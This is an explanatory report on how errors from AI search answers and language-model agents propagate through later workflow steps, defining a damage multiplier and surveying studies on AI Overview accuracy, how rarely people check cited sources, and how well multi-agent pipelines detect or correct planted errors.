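# How AI errors spread through later steps, and how the damage grows with dependence on them

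## What is error propagation, and what does a damage multiplier measure?

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in one step of a process carries over to later steps that use that step's output. Engineers have long used the term for measuring instruments and control systems. Researchers now also apply it to systems built on large language models, in which the text one model produces becomes part of the next model's prompt. A wrong claim does little harm if nobody uses it, but it can do harm at each step if an analysis, a report and then a decision all rest on it. The total harm may be many times what the claim did where it first appeared.

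AI search is a common source of such mistakes. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, whereas an AI search system retrieves pages and writes an answer from them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) calls such a system an answer engine, which takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written response that cites web sources for its claims. According to Google's guidance for website owners, the model issues several related queries at once, Google's ranking systems return pages from the search index, and the model writes a response with links to pages that support it. The response can be wrong because a retrieved page is wrong or out of date, or because the model misstates a page that is right. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company's AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026.

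Many of these answers go no further than the person who asked, but others enter a workflow, a series of steps in which analysis, drafting and decisions depend on the answer. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built such a workflow from four agents, each a language model with an assigned role. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates with them, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer looks for inconsistencies. In their illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% annual increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the result. Their Researcher reads filings rather than the web, but a wrong AI search answer could enter the workflow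 at the same step.

This report covers only accidents, like the one in that example, though attackers can exploit the same paths. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a software security organisation, includes cascading failures alongside hijacked goals and poisoned memory. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which drew 36 kinds of workflow failure from 55 studies, lists error propagation and external attack separately, which is a sensible distinction. Experiments blur it a little because researchers often plant errors so that they can follow them, as Singh and Pawar did with 346. The results are still relevant to accidents because later agents receive a planted error in the same way as a natural one, though it may be easier or harder to spot.

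### The basic terms

A **handoff** is the point where one step's output becomes another step's input. The **error rate**, g, is the probability that a step produces a new error from correct input. It excludes errors caused by incorrect input, because including them would count the same mistake again at every step it reached.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, keep the two apart in a simple model where every output is either sound or corrupted. Let m be the chance that a step's input is corrupted, and c the chance that a check catches the corruption. The chance that the step's output is corrupted is then

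g + (1 − g)(1 − c)m

Here g accounts for new errors, and the rest of the expression accounts for inherited errors that the check missed. If g is 9% and there are no checks, 9% of outputs are wrong after one step and about 17% after two, and nearly half of the errors in that 17% are inherited. Anand and Singh tested this mathematical model against simulations of itself, not against working AI systems, but new and inherited errors can be counted the same way in working systems.

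A wrong input does not always produce a wrong output, because an agent may reject, revise or adopt the misleading information, as Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. **Adoption** means that a later step uses a wrong claim as a premise, rather than merely repeating or rejecting it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a false claim as adopted if the new output logically entails it, or if the output's conclusion would not hold without it. Searching for the false sentence would miss many cases of the second kind. For example, a report can depend on a wrong cost figure but print only the growth rate.

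**Dependence**, w, is the expected loss passed to one next step per unit of loss at the present step. When the stakes are equal at both steps, w is the chance that the next step adopts the error. The nearest published quantity is Xie and colleagues' propagation probability, the chance in one round of exchange that a false claim in one agent's output leads another agent to use it. The value fitted to their experiments was 0.92 when the agents worked in layers, one after another, and 0.37 when they all exchanged messages with one another.

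Even with a figure as low as 0.37, the false claim reached 98% of the agents in the all-to-all arrangement, against 92% in the layered one. Each agent in the all-to-all arrangement had many neighbours to pick the claim up from, and several rounds in which to do it. The structure of the workflow therefore needs its own terms. **Fan-out**, b, is the number of next steps that use a given output. (Google uses "query fan-out" for something different, the batch of searches behind one question.) **Depth**, d, is the number of successive handoffs after the step where the error arose.

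**Local loss**, L0, is the loss a wrong output causes at its own step if nothing else uses it. An example is the dollar value of an hour somebody spends on a useless lead. **Expected loss** is the probability of an error times the loss it causes, summed over all possible errors.

A **check** is any test of an output by a person, program or model. Its **catch rate**, c, is the share of wrong outputs it detects. A check raises a **false alarm** when it rejects a correct output. Anand and Singh's catch rate is narrower because their check intercepts only inherited errors, so even a perfect check of this kind does not change g.

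### The damage multiplier

The **damage multiplier**, M, is the expected loss that one wrong output causes across all steps, divided by the loss it causes at its own step. It follows that

expected loss per output = g × L0 × M

No standard definition of a damage multiplier exists, so this reference uses its own. The name follows the fiscal multiplier in economics, which is the change in national output per dollar of public spending.

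An M of 1 means that the harm stopped where it started, while an M of 5 means that every dollar lost at the original step led to four more dollars of loss later. Because the total includes the loss at the original step, M cannot fall below 1 unless the mistake does some good downstream. M depends on where in the workflow the error occurs as much as on the kind of error. The same mistake by the same model has an M of 1 at the last step and perhaps a much larger M at the start. Where several steps can go wrong, each has its own g, L0 and M, and the expected loss of the whole workflow is the sum of g × L0 × M over those steps.

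Suppose a firm asks an AI search system for the size of a market. Two analyses use the answer, two further pieces of work use each analysis, and the doubling continues through four handoffs. The figures in this running example are illustrative, not measured.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the AI search answer | g | 9% |
| Local loss | L0 | $100 |
| Fan-out | b | 2 |
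| Depth | d | 4 |
| Dependence | w | 0.9 |

The successive handoffs lead to 2, 4, 8 and 16 direct or indirect uses of the answer, for a total of 30 later uses. Each has the same $100 at stake. Without these later uses, the expected loss per answer would be 9% of $100, or $9. With them, it is $9 × M, where M is the damage multiplier. M would be 1 if no later step adopted a wrong answer, and 31 if a wrong answer cost the full $100 at its own step and at every later use. Between those limits, M depends on w.

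### Accumulation, spread and rising cost

A long workflow can go wrong often even if no error propagates, because new errors accumulate. Suppose that each of the 31 outputs in the example (the original answer and the 30 that follow it) had an independent 9% chance of a new error, and that no error crossed a handoff. The chance of at least one wrong output would still be about 95% (one minus 0.91 to the 31st power). *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a limit for this accumulation. When n agents work on independent subtasks and any one error spoils the result, the whole fails at most n times as often as a single agent. In the formula, accumulation adds more products to the sum, each with an M of 1.

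Spread differs in that only one step has made a mistake. Other outputs are wrong because they carry over that mistake, so they tend to be wrong together. If the later steps in the running example never err on their own, all 31 outputs are right 91% of the time, and a large share are wrong at once the other 9%. An average error rate across the workflow would not show this pattern.

An error can also become more costly without reaching more steps. Suppose an analysis that relies on the market figure has $300 at stake instead of $100, and its chance of adopting the error is still 0.9. The expected loss passed on is now $270 for every $100 lost at the original step, so w is 2.7. This is why dependence is defined in terms of loss rather than as a probability, which could never exceed 1. The formula accounts for both spread and rising cost through M.

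An early error left in a model's context may make later mistakes more likely, even mistakes about something else. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a recurrence in which each earlier failure slightly raises the chance of the next. If steps are equally difficult, the chance of failure at step t is roughly q(1 + k)^(t−1), where q is the chance with a clean history and k is the strength of the effect. With q at 9% and k at 0.1, the chance of failure at the fifth step is about 13%. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not estimate k, so the 0.1 is only an example. When an earlier error causes a later mistake in this way, the resulting losses count toward the earlier error's M, and g covers only what goes wrong after correct input.

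### Related measures

Several published ratios sound like M but measure something else. The most misleading term is "amplification factor". *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two of them. One divides the failure rate of a team of agents by that of a single agent, and is about 1.1 to 1.3. The other estimates, from execution logs, how much extra computational work coordination failures create. It ranges from about 4 to 17, but a value of 17 does not mean seventeen times as many failures. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) uses the term for how prediction errors grow through the successive reasoning steps of one model.

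*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) divides the error score of the last response in a chain by that of the first. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644, so the later agents reduced the error overall, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This is evidence that handoffs do not always make errors worse. But the agents all saw the original question and were refining an answer to it, which gives more opportunity for correction than building a budget on that answer would. A factor of 0.644 also does not imply an M below 1. If loss were proportional to the error score, and all the later error came from the first response, the first and last responses alone would together give an M of 1.644.

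Other measures don't include loss. Yu and colleagues run a workflow with and without an injected error and measure how much the final output changes relative to the size of that error. They call this susceptibility and state that it is not a probability of failure. The survival rate is the share of errors still present in the final output. It was 60.7% in Singh and Pawar's workflow without checks. The rate doesn't measure harm, because a surviving error may be trivial, and an error deleted from the final report may already have misled someone who read a draft. Xie and colleagues also give a condition for a false claim to spread in its early stages. The propagation probability, multiplied by a number that describes how densely the agents are connected, must exceed the rate at which agents drop the claim.

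The measure most similar to M is the "compounding factor" in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act on the wrong entity, such as the wrong customer's account. It is the average number of wrong actions in workflows that contain at least one. This average would equal M if every wrong action did the same damage and the later ones all stemmed from the first. But some actions do more damage than others, and in this average a misdirected email counts as much as a misdirected payment.

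## How often are AI search answers wrong, and how often does anyone check them?

The 9% error rate in the running example is illustrative, but it matches a real measurement. In February 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, answered about 9% of a set of factual questions incorrectly. Oumi, an AI startup, ran the test for the New York Times, which published the results in April. The input to a search step is the user's question, so g for that step includes errors from bad web pages as well as the model's own mistakes.

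### Short factual questions

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software entered each question into Google and saved the overview and the passages it cited. Oumi used GPT-5, a language model, to judge whether each answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of both models' judgements.

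The Decoder, an AI news site, reports the results for 4,326 searches. In October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, 85% were correct. By February, Google had switched to Gemini 3, and 91% were correct. But over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were correct and had full support for every claim.

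Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that a Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by up to about three percentage points. Three points is a third of a 9% error rate, so mistakes in the question set could still matter. The comparison also doesn't answer the objection about what people search for, because both sets contain the same kind of question.

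That second objection is the main reason not to apply the 9% directly to ordinary searches. Each SimpleQA question is hard and has one short answer. Many everyday searches are easier, while others ask for advice or a comparison and have no single right answer, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Oumi also scored only the fact each question asked for, so an overview that gave the right date and then added a false detail still counted as correct.

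The error rate can vary a lot even among simple questions. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) measured the accuracy of AI overviews on yes-or-no questions in Chinese. Excluding uncertain answers, accuracy was above 82% when the true answer was yes and below 60% when it was no. Someone who asks whether a false rumour is true therefore faces a much higher error rate than someone who asks about a true one.

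### Trending searches, news and health

The New York Times, in an extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on five trillion searches a year. That estimate holds only if overviews appear on a large share of searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), 13.7% of 55,393 queries produced an overview. The queries were trending on Google in March and April 2026, and about half were about sports. If overviews appeared on only 13.7% of all searches, a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

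Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page addressed the point in 7.0% of all claims, the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4%, and a cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flyby.

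The 2.7% is the closest of these figures to an error rate, although the cited page may sometimes be wrong instead. It is a rate per claim, and an overview contained about 13 claims. If contradicted claims were scattered at random, about 30% of overviews would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower that share. The right value of g therefore depends on what the next step uses. The rate per claim applies when an analyst copies one figure from an overview, but a model that takes in the whole overview is exposed to every error in it.

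AI assistants have done worse on questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. With minor problems included, the figure was 81%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

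The journalists' 45% covers more kinds of fault than Oumi's 9%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Sofia Globe, a Bulgarian news site, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The 20% is the better comparison with Oumi's figure. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC also lists refusals to answer and an over-confident tone among the faults, though neither is a factual error. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in this one.

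People still quote an older figure of 60% from a March 2025 test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that the tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. The test is now mainly of historical interest. It measured whether the tools could credit news to the right publisher, and the models behind them have changed since.

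In the most recent measurement, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians list what a good answer should include and avoid. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them, and GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim, including some that had passed the general check.

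The error rate for health answers could be about 7% or about 22%, depending on how specifically the grader looks for mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues think the general check understates the errors. But physicians probably named a claim to avoid where they expected a mistake, so 22% may be too high for health questions as a whole. The questions also averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search.

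### Agents that search over many steps

A deep research agent runs many searches, reads the results and writes a report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared the conclusions of three 2025 agents from OpenAI and Perplexity with Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical evidence. Depending on the agent and the test conditions, 55% to 75% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Nearly all contained a claim that the review did not support, which is less worrying because a claim can be true without being in the review. The agents did better than models without deep research, but the reviews supported only about 61% of the claims from one of the OpenAI agents.

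Newer agents rarely invent sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents running on models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6. Only 0.7% of the citations were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. DeepSeek-V4 produced most of the citations, and weighting each model equally raises the 15.9% to about 30%. A program that only tests whether a cited paper exists would miss almost all of the faulty citations.

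A deep research system is itself a workflow, often with separate agents for planning, searching and writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and estimates a mistake rate for each agent to find where the mistakes arise. A developer needs these separate rates to repair the system, but a firm that only uses the finished report can treat the whole system as one step with one g.

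### How often people open the sources

In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of American adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). In February, 60% had told Pew that they read the summaries (Pew Research Center, 2026, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*).

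People rarely click the sources cited in an AI overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing that 900 US adults had agreed to let software record. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16% for pages without one).

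These data are from March 2025. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April by repeating the searches, so some people may have seen different ones. The study also can't show that the overviews caused the drop in clicks, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of query. But the 1% click rate on cited sources is so low that even with moderate errors in the data, clicks would still be rare. If people are no more likely to click when the answer is wrong, they catch at most about 1% of wrong answers by checking cited sources. They may still catch some from their own knowledge or with another search.

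Low-stakes questions explain part of this, since people don't need to verify something like a film's running time. But people often don't click on sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's sources, but even there they clicked only about 12% of the time and hovered over a source about 22% of the time. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the browsing data.

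Checking is much more common when it is easy and people know they are in a test. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button next to it. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages the participants opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted an ordinary website on every question, and 63 never did. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links. The real rate of checking is probably lower, because many people dropped out when they learned that they had to install the extension.

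### Whether people notice errors

In the same experiment, people were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their general trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether they opened one. The number of ordinary websites a person visited did not predict whether they got the question right. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so this finding may not hold for easier ones. For example, when asked about the deadliest single man-eating animal, which was a tigress, the chatbot answered with the mosquito, which many web pages call the deadliest animal. People who tended to consult a second AI system scored higher, although a second system can share the first one's mistakes.

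*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested people who answered questions about a video with an AI assistant's help. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful or misleading. An employee who passes on a wrong answer may therefore sound as sure as one who passes on a right answer, so a colleague can't use that confidence to decide what to check.

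*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't tell people which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 experiments and similar studies, found that general warnings about errors had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Most of the studies recorded only whether people relied on a wrong answer, so they don't show whether those people never doubted it or doubted it and didn't check.

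How well people check an AI answer also depends on what they check it against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked answers using a full document, retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation. The passages and explanations both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy, but people given explanations missed more of the AI's errors. When an answer combined information into a list or summary, people were somewhat less accurate with passages or explanations than with the full document. A market estimate drawn from several reports is this kind of answer.

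### Why a correct answer can be costly to verify

If a linked page states the answer plainly, a reader can confirm it in a minute. Otherwise, the reader has to start a new search, which takes just as long even if the answer was right. In Oumi's February test, 91% of overviews were correct, but 56% of those were not fully supported. That means about 51% of all overviews were correct but not fully supported, while 9% were wrong. Even if every wrong overview also lacked full support, about 85% of the overviews without full support would still be correct. A reader who rejected all of them would reject more than half of the correct answers.

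Agnoli and colleagues found an even weaker link between support and accuracy. They estimate that the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements with citations, and that 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. But overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher on the physicians' lists, and those with no sources scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model writes the answer mostly from what it learned in training, then finds pages that seem to match. In that case, readers could learn little from the citations about where the answer came from.

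Answers with more sources take longer to check. Xu and colleagues found a median of eight per overview, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found averages from about 7 for Gemini to 15 for ChatGPT. If a reader needed two minutes per page, an illustrative figure, checking an answer with eight sources would take 16 minutes. At an error rate of 9%, about one answer in 11 is wrong, so the reader would spend nearly three hours for each wrong answer among those checked, and would still miss any error the pages themselves contain.

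## What happens to a wrong answer as later steps build on it?

A wrong figure is easiest to check while it is still in the same form as the figure in its source. After later steps calculate with it, explain it and summarise it, a checker has much less to compare with the original. Singh and Pawar's Boeing example shows this over four steps.

### How an error changes form

The error is easiest to catch in the Researcher's cost figure of $71.2 billion, because anyone with the filing can look up the line and find $63.1 billion. To test the Analyst's 8.3% annual increase, a checker has to find the costs for both years and redo the division. On the example's numbers, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true cost would have fallen by about 4% instead of rising by 8.3%.

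The Writer's explanation, supply chain disruptions, is a new claim about a cause, so it needs a different kind of evidence. It sounds reasonable because many manufacturers have had such disruptions. By the time the Reviewer reads the report, the cost, the growth rate and the explanation all agree, so checking for inconsistencies won't reveal a problem.

| Step | What the text claims | What a checker would need |
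|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | One line of the filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% | Both years' costs, and the calculation |
| Writer | Supply chain disruptions raised costs | Both years' costs, and evidence about the cause |
| Reviewer | The analysis is sound | All of the above, for every claim in the report |

Part of the problem is that each agent receives only the text the previous agent wrote, without the source documents, a record of where a figure came from or any indication of how reliable it is. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how uncertainty is lost at a handoff. An agent often has to commit to one value before it has resolved its doubts, because the next step needs a definite value. If a search finds two conflicting market sizes and the agent enters one in a spreadsheet, the cell looks the same as if every source had agreed.

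The market figure in the running example could change form in the same way. One analysis might use it to forecast sales, and a later step might use the forecast to plan hiring. A manager who reviews the hiring plan sees how many people the company would hire, but may not know that this number depends on an AI search answer.

### How far detection falls

Singh and Pawar measured the effect with 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about company filings. After the Researcher extracted the figures for each question, a program altered two or three of them, for a total of 346 errors. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The other three agents then worked as usual.

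Two detectors examined the text after each step. One was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which acted as an auditor and judged from the text alone whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct answer, the relevant extracts from the filings and the Researcher's original output. Few real workflows could run such a program, because it needs the correct answer in advance.

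| Text examined | GPT-4o | Matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' performance dropped most at the first handoff, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer's step made little difference, which suggests that calculation and rewriting make errors harder to detect than editing does. In the final output, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors.

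The 82 undetected errors (23.7%) probably include some that had dropped out of the report, because the experiment counted all 346 errors at every stage, whether or not the altered figure was still in the text. In the run without checks that gave the 60.7% survival rate, which used a different model, 92.2% of the altered figures were still present after the Analyst's step, but only 65.9% after the Writer's. Other undetected errors may have left behind a growth rate that depends on the altered figure even though the figure itself was gone, which is more dangerous. The published percentages don't separate these two cases.

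At least one detector caught 70.5% of the errors at every stage, so most errors stayed detectable throughout, at least to a detector that had the right answers.

### Whether a better model would catch more

In their second experiment, Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's altered text to four other models and compared their detection rates with GPT-4o's 72.0%. Their rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 75.7%. Errors were easiest to detect at this stage because they were still plain numbers. Singh and Pawar project that even the Qwen model's rate would fall to between 60% and 65% by the last stage, but they did not test this.

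The four models detected 71% to 98% of altered percentages, compared with 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that is 12 points too high often looks odd, whereas a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar conclude that what any model can detect without the source has a ceiling. This is convincing for small errors, because a plausible number gives no sign of being wrong. But a range of 36 percentage points between models suggests that ability also matters a great deal, and the experiment can't show where the ceiling lies. The paper also gives no false alarm rates for these models, so a model that flagged more figures of every kind, including correct ones, would have scored higher.

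Both experiments used large, planted, numerical errors. Even the Boeing figure, which is 12.8% too high, is closer to the truth than any dollar amount the program was set to produce. Smaller errors would probably be harder to spot, and errors in words could behave differently. The agents in the first experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and worked in a single sequence. A current model might question an odd figure more often, and a Reviewer with access to the filings would have a much easier job. The order of the results is likely to hold more widely than the percentages, because a derived claim takes more work to check than the figure behind it, whichever model does the checking.

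### Adoption despite contrary evidence

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later step rejects a wrong answer when it also has the right evidence. They studied a single handoff, in which one model drafted an answer and a second model received the draft together with enough evidence to answer the question itself. They compared the second model's answers with the draft hidden and with it visible, using five receiving models and five sets of tasks. The tasks covered reading comprehension, questions that combine several facts, and database queries.

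The receiving models could answer 2,667 of the items correctly on their own. When they saw the draft, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. The rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher than 11.1%, because the 2,667 items include some with correct drafts, and 90% of these errors that the researchers could trace followed a wrong draft.

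In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers audited (94%), the receiving model gave the same wrong answer as the draft, so the models were not simply getting confused. In another test, the researchers reversed a draft's conclusion while keeping most of its wording, and the receiving model's accuracy rose or fell accordingly. In their written reasoning, two of the stronger models often cited the correct evidence and then followed the draft anyway.

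Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the model to prioritize the evidence. Letting the model answer before seeing the draft didn't help either, and step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. A general warning may not be enough to make up for uncertainty lost in a handoff.

Drafts also helped the receiving model on many items it would otherwise have got wrong, including some where the draft's own answer was wrong. In one set of difficult questions, drafts with a wrong final answer often contained the correct answer in their reasoning, and the receiving model could pick it out. Across all items with evidence, help and harm almost cancelled out. Simply hiding earlier work from later steps would therefore remove about as much help as harm.

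These results suggest that dependence, w, varies with what other information is available to the next step. The 0.9 in the running example suits an analysis that has no other estimate of the market size. An analyst with good independent data would adopt a wrong answer less often, but would still do so sometimes. Gong and colleagues used tasks with one definite answer and supplied near-perfect evidence, so their rates may not apply to open-ended work with patchy sources.

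### When later steps reduce the error

The best evidence that errors can shrink comes from Jamshidi and colleagues, who ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The ratio of final to initial error score was 0.837 in the two-agent chains and 0.644 in the three-agent chains, so a third agent appeared to reduce the error further.

No average in the study was above one, but some individual claims got worse. The researchers matched each false or unsupported claim with its closest equivalent in the next response. Later agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse, and deleted most of the rest. Deleting a claim lowers the error score even if it removes something useful, which helps to explain why factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time.

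The order of the models makes the ratio hard to interpret. The paper's averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. The score might have fallen partly because Llama's answers score lower whether or not it has earlier drafts to improve. Some of the correction was probably real, though. In separate chains where GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with an average of about 0.418 when it went first.

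The only hint of a ratio above one comes from the same test of model order. The paper says that later rewriting increased the error in chains that began with Llama and ended with DeepSeek-V3, but it does not give the starting score. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and longer chains, which would have been closer to the Boeing workflow, but they report no results from them.

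These agents were refining an answer rather than building on it, so a false claim about chloroplasts would still be about chloroplasts after each revision, and each agent could check it against what it learned in training. A model is unlikely to know a particular company's costs, and even less likely to recognise a wrong cost from a growth rate calculated from it.

Agents also correct many of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 natural errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in a group of tasks on desktop and browser programs, and from 32.8% in a group of tasks on websites. Half of these recoveries took at most two or three steps. The agents and the records differed between the two groups, so the gap may not mean that websites are harder.

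Newer models may recover more often. On tasks where all three models in the first group made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. But recovering from only some of the errors did little to help agents complete a task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, compared with 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of this difference.

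Many of these errors were easy to notice because the screen showed the result. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem at the next step and later reopened the airline's site. A wrong market size in a spreadsheet produces no such signal, because the calculation still runs normally.

Agents seem to correct each other's errors less often than their own. *MASIF* (2026) classified how multi-agent systems absorbed intermediate errors. In 20.3% of cases the agent that made the error repaired it almost immediately, and in another 14.3% it found a way around the problem. Apart from trivial cases such as mechanical retries, these systems tolerated errors mainly through recovery within a single agent.

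An agent that corrects its own mistake before the handoff lowers the error rate, g, because its finished output is right. Only correction after the handoff lowers w, and therefore the damage multiplier, M. If most correction happens within the agent that made the mistake, fewer wrong answers get through, but each may do almost as much damage as before.

### Whether earlier mistakes cause new ones

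So far, the later errors have all been versions of the original one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes also lead it to make new ones, an effect they call **self-conditioning**. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so any fall in accuracy came from new errors rather than inherited ones.

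Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate with long histories, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history had no errors. But errors in the history still made larger models less accurate, probably because language models learn to continue the pattern in front of them, even when it is a pattern of mistakes.

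Sinha and colleagues did not find the effect in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, which may be why the mistakes had no influence.

The addition task is artificial, and the evidence from realistic work is rougher. The same researchers searched annotated failures from three tests of agents for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in one test resembled self-conditioning, 33% in another and 48% in the third. Reading the failures afterward can't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

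In a related experiment, Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) had a small Qwen3 model number a series of records with thinking turned off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on its own. When Serval raised one earlier number by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each new message also stated the last correct number, the count returned to normal in all 20 runs, usually after one step. The model made no new counting errors, so this is inheritance and not self-conditioning. It is the simplest case of an analyst copying a wrong figure and doing everything else right.

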